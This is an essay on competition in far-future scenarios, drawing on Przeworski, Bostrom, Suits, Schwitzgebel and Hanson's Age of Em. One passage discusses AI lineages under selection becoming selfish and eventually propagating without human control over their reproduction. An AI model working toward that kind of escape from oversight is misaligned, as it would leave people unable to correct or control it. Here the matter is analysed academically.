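# Real rivalry in the far future: open competition or a protective world authority

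## What makes a rivalry real

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about how much competition the far future should contain. Some want people, firms, communities or digital minds (minds that run as software) to keep competing for things that matter to them, since a life in which nobody can lose anything may come to seem pointless. Others expect unchecked competition to spread whatever helps a contestant win and to crowd out much of what people value. They look to a single world authority to prevent this.

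Much depends on the kind of competition, because some losses are more serious than others. A person can lose a friendly game of chess, a restaurant can lose its customers to the one across the street and go bankrupt, and a country can lose a war and cease to exist.

### A game, a bankruptcy and a war

The chess game is a simulated contest because its result changes nothing outside the game except what the players choose to attach to it. In *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls the aims of such play "disposable ends" and gives the example of a board game in which the player with the most green tokens wins. Nobody wants the tokens before the game. The players may care intensely about them while playing, then put them away in a bag afterwards. Strong feeling is therefore a poor guide to what is at stake. Nguyen also describes playing racquetball with a spouse,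 where someone may try hard to win every match and still sensibly refuse free lessons, because lopsided matches would be no fun. Poker for money is different, since the players want the money whether or not they are playing.

A contest has real stakes when its outcome changes something the contestants care about apart from the contest, and nobody is ready to undo that outcome. Nguyen retells a friend's story about a ten-year-old who so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that he kept offering his father free cash in order to bankrupt him again. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes something similar in real economies, where some firms spend more than they earn because another institution, typically the state, pays the difference. The more likely a firm thinks a rescue is, the "softer" its budget constraint and the less it responds to prices. Stakes can therefore be more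 or less real, and expecting a rescue may change contestants' conduct as much as receiving one.

A restaurant that no one will rescue is in a bounded contest. The stakes are real, but externally enforced rules limit what a loser can lose and what a winner can take. If the owners have formed a limited company, they lose what they invested, but the company's creditors generally cannot take their houses. The rival across the street gets the customers but has no claim on the losing family's labour. These limits are not a rescue, because the owners still lose their restaurant.

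In an unbounded contest no such rules hold, and the loser can lose everything. War between states was often like this. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, uses the term "state death" for a country's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, which Fazal links to nationalist resistance among the conquered. But when Austria, Prussia and Russia finished partitioning Poland in 1795, nobody was ready to restore it, and it did not return as an independent state for more than a century.

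Conquest became much rarer after 1945. Fazal gives much of the credit to a norm against taking territory by force, which governments wrote into the United Nations Charter and which the United States had its own reasons to uphold. Wars continued, and losers still lost lives and governments, but victors seldom absorbed whole countries. When Iraq tried to absorb Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition forced it out. An activity can thus move from unbounded towards bounded if somebody enforces a limit, and it can move back. In *State Death*, Fazal warned that violent conquest could become common again if American power or preferences shifted.

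### Who enforces the limits

Elections are also bounded contests, and their history suggests that the bounds are hard to establish. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2014) recalls telling a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that winning or losing mattered less than "what we would lose". Rulers who expect prison or exile after a defeat have a strong reason to avoid a fair vote.

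Przeworski's figures, from some 3,000 elections since 1788, fit this. As of 2008, sixty-eight countries had never had a peaceful transfer of power between parties through an election. In countries that held regular elections, the first change of government took nine elections on average, the second took 3.4 more, and the third another 2.3. Przeworski attributes this pattern to rulers learning from experience that a defeated government survives. But countries that reach a first change may be richer or calmer to begin with, which may explain part of the pattern.

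It is not obvious what makes a national government leave office, given that no higher power orders it out. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, answers with a model in which a coin toss, not necessarily a fair one, decides who governs. The winner takes a share *x* of whatever there is to divide, where *x* is more than half, and the loser gets 1 − *x*. Write *V* for the value each side places on continuing to play by the rules after this round, and *R* for what each side expects from a violent conflict. The loser accepts defeat if

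(1 − *x*) + *V*(loser) > *R*(loser),

and the winner agrees to toss the coin again if

*x* + *V*(winner) > *R*(winner).

For example, suppose two sides divide 100 units each term, with a fair coin deciding who wins and the winner taking 70. The loser gets 30 now and can expect an average of 50 in every later term. Suppose also that a war would give each side an even chance of taking everything for good, but would permanently destroy a fifth of it. War is then worth an average of 40 a term to each side. Compared with going to war, accepting defeat gives the loser 10 less now but an average of 10 more in each later term, which is worthwhile unless the loser heavily discounts the future. If the winner took 95 instead, the loser would give up 35 now and need four later terms to make up the loss. Winners therefore have a reason to take less, because taking more makes rebellion more attractive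 to the loser.

In this model, enforcement comes from the loser's ability to fight, not from a higher authority. That protection lasts only while the loser remains strong. A ruler with unchecked control would enjoy what Przeworski calls "increasing returns to power", because the ruler could use each advantage to weaken the people who might resist the next one. He also reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds more than two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, although national income predicts their survival far better.

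The same problem arises at a global scale, where one contestant might pull so far ahead that nobody could resist it. In a multipolar future, several independent powers persist and none can impose its will on all the others. Those powers might be states, firms, AI systems or settlements on other planets.

A singleton is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can control the major features of its domain and prevent any threat to its supremacy. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists several possible forms, including a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful AI and a universal, self-enforcing moral code.

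Neither term specifies how much competition there would be. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain many different agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could allow any number of bounded contests, but it would have to exclude a contest for supremacy. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi makes a related distinction between competition that somebody sets up for a purpose, such as firms competing for customers, and competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose. Only the unplanned kind leads to what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, one that develops in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

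Advanced AI could turn this into a practical decision. Assadi considers AI systems that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people, and that might come to make the most important decisions and enforce the laws. Such systems need not age or die, and their operators might be able to reset them if their goals drifted, so the goals that some group of humans first gave them could last indefinitely. Whoever chose those goals would also decide how much room to leave for rivalry that can hurt. An AI told to reverse every serious loss would turn all contests into something close to games. If it were told never to interfere, the strongest contestants would set the limits, or there would be none. Founders of a world government would face much the same decision, and their choice would be hard to revise if the arrangement proved as stable as Bostrom thinks a singleton might be.

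### Stakes and selection

People fear competition both because some lose and because it changes what sort of people, firms or minds exist. It does this through selection, the process by which inherited or copied traits become more common because those who have them grow or multiply faster. *The Units of Selection*, by the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the standard account of the conditions for selection. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect their rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin added that the inheritance could be cultural as well as genetic.

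The conditions for selection include neither scarcity nor conflict. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, one of which divides faster. If one strain divides every twenty minutes and the other every thirty, a single cell of each will have become eight cells and four cells after an hour. The slower strain has as many cells as it would have had alone, but its share of the population keeps shrinking, so selection occurs even though neither strain has anything at stake.

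An election is the reverse case. The losers lose something real, since the winners can tax them, regulate their conduct and imprison them under laws they opposed. But the winning party gets a term of office and does not multiply. Losing parties can still copy the winner's methods, and because cultural inheritance is enough for selection, a style of campaigning may spread through a whole party system.

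Contests that destroy the loser add another complication. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) examines a case of pure "culling", in which a population contains two types, one type dies of disease at a higher rate, and nobody reproduces. Godfrey-Smith largely accepts that culling is only a part of evolution by natural selection and does not amount to it alone. Culling still matters to anyone who wants to preserve particular traits, because the hardier type becomes a larger share of the population as the other dies off. A rule that stopped winners from multiplying would therefore not be enough if losers kept dying. A bounded contest caps losses to prevent culling and caps gains to prevent winners from multiplying at everyone else's expense.

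It also matters who decides which variants multiply. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition between companies and militaries will make them selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) agrees that AI systems meet the conditions, since models differ, later versions descend from earlier ones, and the market eliminates weaker ones. But he rejects the conclusion that they will become selfish. Dogs also meet the conditions, and most dogs are friendly, because breeders control their reproduction and select against aggression.

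This seems right as long as the breeders stay in charge and remain free to choose. Hendrycks expects competition to push them to hand more and more decisions to the machines. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) accepts Boudry's argument only for a time. It expects humans to decide "at least initially" which systems get computing resources, and so which lineages grow. But as AI systems come to design their successors, the traits of later systems will also depend on how good earlier ones were at propagating their descendants. Boudry agrees that superintelligent AIs could be quite dangerous if they competed without any human control over their reproduction.

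### Three questions for any proposed future

These distinctions give three questions to ask of any future that includes competition:

- What does the loser lose?
- Who can step in?
- Which traits become commoner because winners grow?

The spread of agriculture, which Assadi discusses at length, shows why all three are necessary. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. The losers had to move, die or take up farming. No authority reached across the societies involved, so nobody could step in. Farming spread because it won land, even though poorer nutrition and the diseases that came with it left early farmers less healthy than foragers. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if they had been able to.

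An election gives much more comfortable answers, mainly because the prize is an office that expires. Most economic competition lies somewhere between the two. A restaurant that wins customers can open more branches run in the same way, and the hope of doing so is a large part of why its owners compete. An authority that prevented this growth might remove much of what made the contest matter to them, but if it allowed the growth, whatever wins customers would keep spreading, whether or not anyone would have chosen it. The problem would be harder with digital minds, which could copy themselves far faster than a restaurant can open branches. It is an open question whether a contest among them could keep real stakes if winning brought no growth.

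## Contests in a world with nothing left to solve

Rivalry without growth is easiest to imagine where everyone already has enough. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligent AI safely and use it well. The result is a "solved world", where no practical purpose requires human effort and people can reshape even their own nature. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), he says he set aside the problems of controlling AI, governing its use and treating digital minds well to ask what people would do once these were solved.

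The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom calls the end of paid work "shallow redundancy". People without jobs would still have good reasons to exercise, study or bring up their children. Under "deep redundancy" those reasons disappear too, because tiny machines could condition a person's body during sleep and an AI could put new skills directly into the brain. Bostrom compares everyday necessities, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape.

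### What people could still want

Bostrom thinks people could replace some of this structure with games. A golfer's goal is to get a ball into eighteen holes using only a golf club, so carrying the ball to each hole by hand would not achieve it. In a solved world, people could treat almost any activity this way by ruling out help from machines. Bostrom calls the result "artificial purpose". Most of these games would be simulated contests.

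Some things would stay scarce however rich people became. These include positional goods, which one person can have only if others do not, such as first place in a race. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who both want the longest yacht. If one owns a yacht of 200 metres and the other builds one of 210, the first must build a longer one to regain the lead, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, an article in The Economist, cites the economist Fred Hirsch's 1977 argument that positional goods make up more of what people want as they grow richer. People then spend more time competing, and the prices of these goods rise.

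Competition for positional goods always leaves somebody a loser, but it may give people little to do. Bostrom points out that if AI systems can do every job better and more cheaply, wanting a longer yacht does not mean that anyone could earn one by working. It is also unclear how much the loser loses. Someone outbid for a house by the sea misses a view that would have been just as pleasant if nobody else had wanted it, while the owner of the second-longest yacht loses only a rank. The Economist reports that Bostrom regards some competition as a failure of coordination, because everyone could agree to stop and spend the time on something better.

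Other people's wishes are a further source of purpose. If A wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes A to do something personally, then A has a task that A did not invent and that no machine can take over. Bostrom admits that this example is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. For example, a community would not keep its traditions if robots performed all its rituals. Spencer Greenberg, who conducts the interview, mentions that a wedding speech may disappoint the couple if the speaker simply asked an AI to write it. Bostrom suspects that people have many such "quiet" reasons for acting, which they overlook now because they have more urgent needs. But nobody has to lose for a ritual or a speech to succeed, so these purposes do not by themselves bring back competition.

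### A pledge to be sad

Scott Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia* gives a starker example. Person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest. If willpower isn't enough to keep the pledge, A can use technology to induce the sadness. B now has to climb the mountain to save A from misery. A also has a reason to take part, because the pledge gives B a purpose and so makes a difference in the world. Alexander finds this a little gimmicky.

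The stake can be real even though the pledge is contrived. People create stakes on purpose whenever they bet or make a promise, and someone who bets a house and loses the bet loses the house. If A would truly be miserable, and B cares about A anyway, the climb affects something B cares about apart from the climb.

A real stake also requires that nobody stands ready to undo the outcome, and the pledge is weak here. A could withdraw it, or an AI could restore A's mood in a moment. B could also stay at home and talk A out of the idea, which would be a much safer way to help. If B thinks there is a nine-in-ten chance that somebody will cheer A up anyway, the climb spares A only a tenth as much misery on average, and B has that much less reason to go. Kornai's firms behaved similarly when they expected a rescue.

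A could make the stake real by making the pledge irrevocable. If B failed, everyone able to help A would then have to leave A miserable. B would have a purpose only because A could suffer needlessly, and B might reasonably resent that, since A would in effect be holding A's own happiness hostage.

Alexander suggests playing in the World Cup as a more natural version. A striker who misses the deciding penalty makes millions of supporters unhappy, and none of them became fans to give the striker a purpose. In a solved world, they could presumably have their disappointment removed, but many might refuse because they would not want to be people who did not mind losing. This stake seems sturdier than the pledge, since it depends on an attachment that people have their own reasons to keep.

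Bostrom also briefly suggests places where the machines would not intervene, and Alexander likes this idea best. Anyone who fell into a crevasse in such a "utopia-free zone" would really die. But the dying climber might regret the choice and scream for help. One solution is a safe word, agreed in advance, that summons a rescue. The climb would then be close to a bounded contest, since a climber in trouble would usually lose the summit rather than their life. Alexander leaves open whether the law should allow zones without a safe word. On mountains today, rescuers sometimes cannot reach a climber. In a solved world they nearly always could, so almost every death in the zone would happen because somebody had decided to allow it.

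### Why a real loss might matter

People who would choose such a zone presumably want more than the feeling of a dangerous climb, which a machine could supply. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a tank in which scientists stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person has selected, such as writing a great novel, and the person believes it is really happening. Nozick thinks people would refuse to plug in for life, and gives three reasons. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct. In a later version, Nozick considers a tank that everyone shares, with each person seeing the same illusion from a different angle, and still finds it objectionable.

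Nozick also describes a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. A solved world is more like this machine than like his experience machine. Nobody deceives its inhabitants, and their houses and medicines are real, but they did not need to do anything to get them. Nozick was most disturbed that all these devices would live people's lives for them.

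Several philosophers think people's reluctance to plug into an experience machine proves little. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) surveys their replies. Some attribute the reluctance to a bias in favour of whatever people already have, since many do not want to leave when the story is reversed and they are told they are already in a machine. Roger Crisp offers the evolutionary explanation that early humans who cared about honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued accomplishment hunted better and won more food and status. Bramble answers that critics who dismiss the intuition against plugging in need to say which intuitions about a good life they would keep. He also separates what people would choose from what would be best for them. Someone could refuse the machine only out of squeamishness, and life in the tank might still not be the best life.

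Even if Nozick is right, his argument is not enough to justify danger. Two friends playing chess in a park are doing something, with a real opponent, in the real world. They have everything Nozick says the tank lacks, except perhaps contact with a deeper reality, yet neither stands to lose anything.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to start the field that LessWrong's *Fun Theory* defines as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. He thinks a race is worth running only if the other runners are real, the runner relies on personal skill and willpower, and the runner could lose. He does not apply these conditions to every goal. In his view, someone who had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer should accept one from a passing alien at once, because the patients' suffering outweighs any enjoyment in the search. Problems like this give life purpose only until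 somebody solves them.

In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky considers whether people also need pain. He doubts the argument that a life without setbacks might be unbearable because stories in which everything goes right are unbearable to read and nearly all the great ones are tragic. The best story and the best life meet different standards, and most people do quite well without the mortal danger found in stories. Stories may also need striving rather than suffering. If people did find an easy life grating, they could alter their brains to remove that reaction. The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering completely and have people motivated by differing degrees of bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks is probably feasible.

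Yudkowsky nevertheless prefers to remove only the pain that destroys people. He describes a world with "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". In effect, he wants life to consist of contests that do limited harm. He calls this "the path of courage", but admits that he has not lived both ways and may just favour the smaller change. He also wonders whether children raised in that gentler world would want to abolish heartbreak too.

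That admission points to a weakness in most praise of danger, which is that the people who praise it are seldom the ones it harms. Readers enjoy a tragedy that the characters have to suffer. Anyone who reports that a brush with death made life more meaningful must have survived it. Alexander imagines bored utopians spending a century as Napoleon, and remarks that the real France of that time was full of starving peasants, prisoners and smallpox victims. A defender of danger can reply that volunteers would take the risks themselves, as mountaineers do. That is a fair answer for a climber with no dependants, but a poor one for a war or any contest in which most of the losers never agreed to take part.

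### Why games might be enough

The philosopher Bernard Suits made a bold case for games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue that reverses Aesop's fable by siding with the idle grasshopper. *Grasshopper Theology*, by Carlson and Bolt, sets out his definition. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the rules, such as getting to the end of a track first. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, such as cutting across the infield. The players accept these rules because the rules make the activity possible. Suits also defined playing a game more simply as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

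Suits then imagined a utopia in which automation supplies anything people want without effort, so every obstacle there is unnecessary. Someone who builds a house by hand has chosen a slow method over an instant one, as a game player does. By this definition, nearly all striving in a solved world would be a game, and the only alternative would be effortless enjoyment. Deborah Vossen, a philosopher of sport, expects newcomers to travel, lie in the sun and play the trombone until they tire of it, and then turn to games, which stay interesting for longer. Other philosophers have asked why anyone should prefer football to a good book, and Carlson and Bolt concede that Suits did little to defend ranking games above other enjoyments.

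Chess suggests that games can survive the arrival of machines that play better than people. IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and The Economist reports that interest in chess has grown since then. Players evidently still care about beating one another even though a computer could beat them all. But professionals play for money they need, and amateurs also have jobs and families. The popularity of chess is therefore much weaker evidence that games could fill a life with nothing else in it.

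Alexander doubts that even sport would last. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from people's genes and exercise plans exactly how much they would lift in two years, only a handful with near-perfect genes would bother to compete. The winner might be whoever never missed a training session, even for a parent's funeral. If people had artificial bodies, the richest competitor could buy the best one. Perhaps athletes could restore the uncertainty by competing in randomly assigned bodies, in a place where nobody remembered the science of training, which would make their own ignorance one of the game's obstacles.

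Suits did not expect his utopia to last. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* quotes the passage in which the inhabitants begin to feel that lives consisting only of games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses made by people are more valuable than those made by computers, and eventually they ban the computers. After some time everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital, and games become pastimes again. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an account of Vossen's work, describes this as a choice "between delusion and oblivion". Vossen looks for an alternative in being "in the zone", when a player is wholly absorbed. That may describe play at its best, but absorption ends when the game does, and the player can still wonder afterwards whether the game mattered.

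A darker fable in *The Grasshopper*, which Mitchell discusses at length, concerns Ivan and Abdul, two retired generals and former enemies who now enjoy each other's company. They are bored, but they find the rules of games too arbitrary to respect, so they start to cheat. A chess game in which one of the tricks involves fast-drying glue turns into an all-night fight. The generals decide that only a fight to the death is free of artificial limits, and Abdul agrees that a victory is worthless if it cannot lead to future domination. They have no quarrel and nothing to gain. If even a few inhabitants of a solved world came to find bounded contests as hollow as the generals did, they would have far more dangerous weapons available to them.

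Bostrom can answer that a life can be good without important achievements, since people in deep utopia would have intense pleasure, beauty and friendship. Hammerton notes that on a leading theory, Thaddeus Metz's, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and people could no longer do that if their efforts were wholly redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough. This seems a reasonable challenge to Metz, though Hammerton complains that Bostrom never works out how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning. Without a way to compare these goods, it is hard to say whether a person should trade a solved world for one with real stakes.

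### How competition could return

People may never get to make that trade, because a solved world might not last. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like present-day people would long remain rich, at peace and in control. He also notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which many people in past societies would have wanted from a utopia. The wish for descendants could matter most, since anyone who acted on it successfully would restart selection.

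In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that something like this would probably happen. "Plastic" is Bostrom's word for a world in which technology gives people almost complete control over their surroundings. Schwitzgebel begins with two things that would stay scarce even there. These are positional goods, since two people cannot both come first, and control over others, since only a despot can make everyone else comply. Bostrom discusses both limits, but Schwitzgebel thinks he underrates them.

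Schwitzgebel expects most high-technology utopias to meet the conditions for selection. The first advanced AI that could copy itself and commit its descendants to a stable design would found a lineage. If new copies appeared faster than old ones disappeared, their numbers would grow exponentially. Once there were several such lineages, or one had split into branches, these would compete. Beings with no interest in reproducing would have to compete too, because they would need some of the same resources.

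Enormous wealth would only postpone the shortage. Schwitzgebel supposes that future beings capture 99.99% of the energy in a region that expands at 99.99% of the speed of light. The region is finite at any given time, and its volume grows roughly with the cube of the time elapsed, so it becomes eight times as large between its thousandth and two-thousandth year. A population that doubled only once a century would become about a thousand times as large in that time. The shortage would be most obvious near the crowded starting point, where ten thousand other superintelligences would have different plans for a mountain that one wanted to turn into candy.

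Schwitzgebel concludes that a future without this kind of competition would be unstable, because a single exponentially growing lineage would be enough to restart the competition. He presents this as a guess and accepts that some futures might avoid it. Falling birth rates in rich countries do not reassure him, since they could be temporary.

The two kinds of scarcity in this argument have different consequences. Competition for positional goods produces losers but not necessarily selection, because owning the longest yacht does not give someone more descendants. If only rank were scarce, people could compete for it indefinitely without one type of person replacing another. Selection begins with the fast-growing lineage, which has to get started before anyone stops it. Schwitzgebel does not discuss an authority strong enough to stop it. Such an authority would have to succeed every time,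 because a single escape might be enough for the lineage to spread.

Schwitzgebel also sees something hopeful in the return of competition. Bostrom worries that people with no difficult and important tasks would be like bored, spoiled children, but Schwitzgebel argues that a crowded world of rival lineages would have plenty of such tasks. He replies similarly to the philosopher Susan Schneider, who has suggested that superintelligent AI might not be conscious because everything would come easily to it. He doesn't expect all the competition to be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation and future beings might choose mates for their artistic taste or benevolence.

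But the competition that gave these beings something worth doing would also select which of them survived. Taste and benevolence would last only if they did not slow the growth of those who had them too much. Even the capacity to enjoy the competition might disappear, as in a scenario of Bostrom's in which minds that enjoy life lose out to minds that do not.

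## Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson has worked since the 1990s on how much of human life would slow a lineage's growth, which is partly an economic question. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) supposes that within about a century engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. He calls this working software copy of a particular person's brain an emulation, or "em". It has that person's memories, skills and habits, and can do a job in a virtual office or through a robot body. The engineers would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares the process to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

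Hanson assumes that engineers could make only small changes to these minds, so ems would be recognisably human. But anyone with spare hardware and access to an em could copy it, including its training.

### How copying lowers wages

In the 1994 article, Hanson explains the effect with the example of a contract lawyer who is an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't particularly want company, and the copy would start without her job, spouse or possessions. She might still agree if she expected the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it had to borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The copy needs no childhood or law school, so it starts work at once and competes with the other contract lawyers. She has the same reason to agree to another copy as long as wages stay above the minimum she would accept on a copy's behalf.

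Most lawyers may refuse to think this way, but a few who do are enough. Unless someone stops them or they agree to hold wages up, they can keep copying themselves until pay falls to the lowest level any of them will accept. Lawyers who want more lose their clients. There are then more contract lawyers than before, and a large share are copies of one person.

Rare talent also stops being expensive, because an able em can be as common as any other. In a passage that economist Bryan Caplan quotes for Econlib, Hanson expects most differences in pay to disappear, except to cover the cost of training. Lawyers would cost little more than janitors, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

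Hanson expects em wages to fall to subsistence, which for a digital mind is the income that just covers the cost of running it. Wages would stop falling sooner if no capable em thought another copy worth making, and few capable people today would work for so little. Hanson thinks this reluctance would not keep wages up, because the ems who accept the lowest pay would multiply. Their copies would share their attitude, and lenders who want their money back would look for more people like them. He does not expect ems to become as poor as possible, however, because an em too poor to work well could not cover its costs, and a lineage that copied itself at every opportunity would eventually lose out to one that invested more carefully.

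Economists call near-subsistence wages "Malthusian" after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that pay falls to that level when population can grow faster than output. Caplan points out that this model has failed for humans for centuries, but he thinks it would apply to minds that people could copy like software. Factories could then produce workers as fast as they produce machines.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models intelligent machines in general, so the argument does not depend entirely on brain scans. At first the machines do a few jobs and make the remaining human work more productive, so human wages rise. Once they can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. This matters because the order of events in *The Age of Em* now looks doubtful. Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, but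 such AI has since advanced quickly, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* questioned this order in 2016, noting that engineers built cars without first imitating muscle. Ems are still an instructive case because they would start with human values, and it is unclear how many they would keep.

### Hanson's figures

Hanson's estimates describe what he thinks would happen if cheap ems came before other human-level AI and entered competitive markets with little regulation. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the situations that meet his main assumptions, and in at least 10% of all future situations.

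Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of what it costs to rent an em's hardware and utilities, once engineers have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs and have found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it would live through nearly three years in one of our days.

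Most wages would go to the thousand most productive "clans", Hanson's word for all the copies of one original person. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson imagines clans with billions or even trillions of members. A thousand originals would be about one in every eight million people alive today.

The world economy doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks. He uses one month in his calculations, and at that rate the economy would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. He bases this estimate partly on a 3D printer that can print half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He also reasons that the next era might outpace the industrial one by about as much as industry outpaced farming.

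In a critical review for Econlib (2016), Caplan calls this the book's craziest claim. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce materials, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. He seems right that two rough analogies cannot support such an extraordinary number. But wages could fall even without such rapid growth if copies multiplied faster than the work available to them.

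### The price of a rest

A simple example shows how these wages would affect an em's life outside work. Suppose hardware costs $1 for each hour an em experiences. Running faster does not save money, because the cost rises in proportion to speed. If competition has pushed pay down to this level, an em that never rests needs $1 an hour. An em that rests a tenth of the time has to pay for ten hours of hardware with nine hours of work, so it needs $10 ÷ 9, or about $1.11, for each hour worked. No employer will pay the extra 11 cents for the same work, so the em that rests will lose the job unless rest raises its hourly output by at least 11%.

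Rest might easily make ems more productive overall. *Book Review* quotes figures from the book that put the loss of mental performance from fatigue at about 0.1% a minute and the recovery from rest at about 1% a minute. At those rates, an em that works for an hour falls from 100% to 94%, averaging 97%, and recovers fully in a six-minute break. If fatigue kept building up at the same rate, an em that worked eight hours without stopping would end the day at 52% and average 76%. The em with breaks produces about 28% more per hour worked, which more than makes up for the time it spends resting.

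But an employer of ems can also get fresh workers by copying a rested em, having the copy work for an hour, deleting it, and starting again from the saved original. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs". A spur also averages 97% of a perfectly fresh em's output, and nobody has to pay for its breaks. On these figures, work that would take a perfectly fresh em one hour costs about $1.32 from the em that never stops, $1.13 from the one that takes breaks and $1.03 from a succession of spurs. An em that takes breaks produces no more per hour worked than a spur, so it would lose any job that a spur could do.

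Whatever a spur learns disappears with it, but Hanson still expects spurs to do most em work, often in tasks lasting about an hour, because they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Breaks would presumably remain most common in jobs where the worker has to remember what happened the day before.

Alexander takes the idea further, suggesting that an employer could give one em a holiday every day, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work them for twenty-four hours and then delete them. At $1 an hour, the daily holiday would cost $24, or 2.4 cents for each copy that remembers it. Every worker would remember a life of constant holidays and start work cheerfully, yet about 99.9% of the firm's ems would be working at any moment.

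Anything else that takes up an em's time must also help its work enough to justify that time. Friendship is fairly likely to survive, since Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, and their members would mostly socialise with each other. Raising children is harder to justify, because an adult copy can start work immediately. Ems would not need sex to reproduce and might suppress it, but in *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to the review, Hanson notes that love and sex help people form and maintain useful relationships. He adds that a wandering mind sometimes notices problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss.

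These are good reasons to expect ems to remain fairly human, at least at first. But each activity would survive only because it helped with the work. Many people today accept lower pay in return for free evenings. An em whose wage only just covered its hardware could not, because it would have no spare income. Hanson's factor of four suggests that some ems would have a little spare income, but an em that used it for leisure would be competing with others that used it to make copies.

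### What a loser loses

Ems, the copied minds in Hanson's economy, don't have to invent a purpose because their competition has real stakes. They need jobs to pay for the hardware they run on, and an em without hardware stops thinking. Clans, the groups of ems copied from the same person, compete to supply more copies, so a clan that loses work to its rivals has fewer members running.

An em's mind would grow inflexible with experience, so after a few subjective centuries it could no longer compete with younger ems. It could then retire by running slowly. In Alexander's example, a year at normal speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. At 1% interest, the savings yield 10 cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely. The em would experience about one week every twenty years.

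Such a retirement might seem short to the em. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two of ordinary time, and he warns that instability limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live. If the era ended in catastrophe after two years, an em running at a thousandth of human speed would have experienced less than eighteen hours of retirement.

A spur usually ends when its task does, however well it performed. Hanson thinks ems would regard this as choosing not to remember an hour's work. In *If Uploads Come First* he compares it to forgetting a party after drinking too much. The comparison is reasonable because the original still exists and has nearly all the spur's memories. But the attitude would spread even if it were mistaken, because ems who saw the end of a spur as a death would refuse to make spurs and would lose work to ems who felt differently.

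Once one clan becomes slightly better at a job, it can supply as many workers as employers want, so a small difference in ability could decide whether a clan has billions of members or only a few. Hanson also expects ems to discriminate against less common clans, which would make a lost position hard to recover. A losing clan could survive as stored files, retirees run at slow speeds or a few specialists, so its main loss would be its share of the future population.

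Hanson expects property law to survive and slavery to be rare, partly because low wages would leave slave owners little profit. Cheap retirement also offers losers some protection. But there is no limit on what a winner can gain, and as with Lewontin's bacteria, faster multiplication is enough to change the makeup of the population even if every loser survives.

Governments could cap those gains by limiting copying. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent subsistence wages, but he thinks it would need strong surveillance that is hard to manage. A ban in one country would only delay ems until another country developed them. He would prefer to tax ems and compensate the people they displaced, though he admits that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would move money from the poor to the relatively rich.

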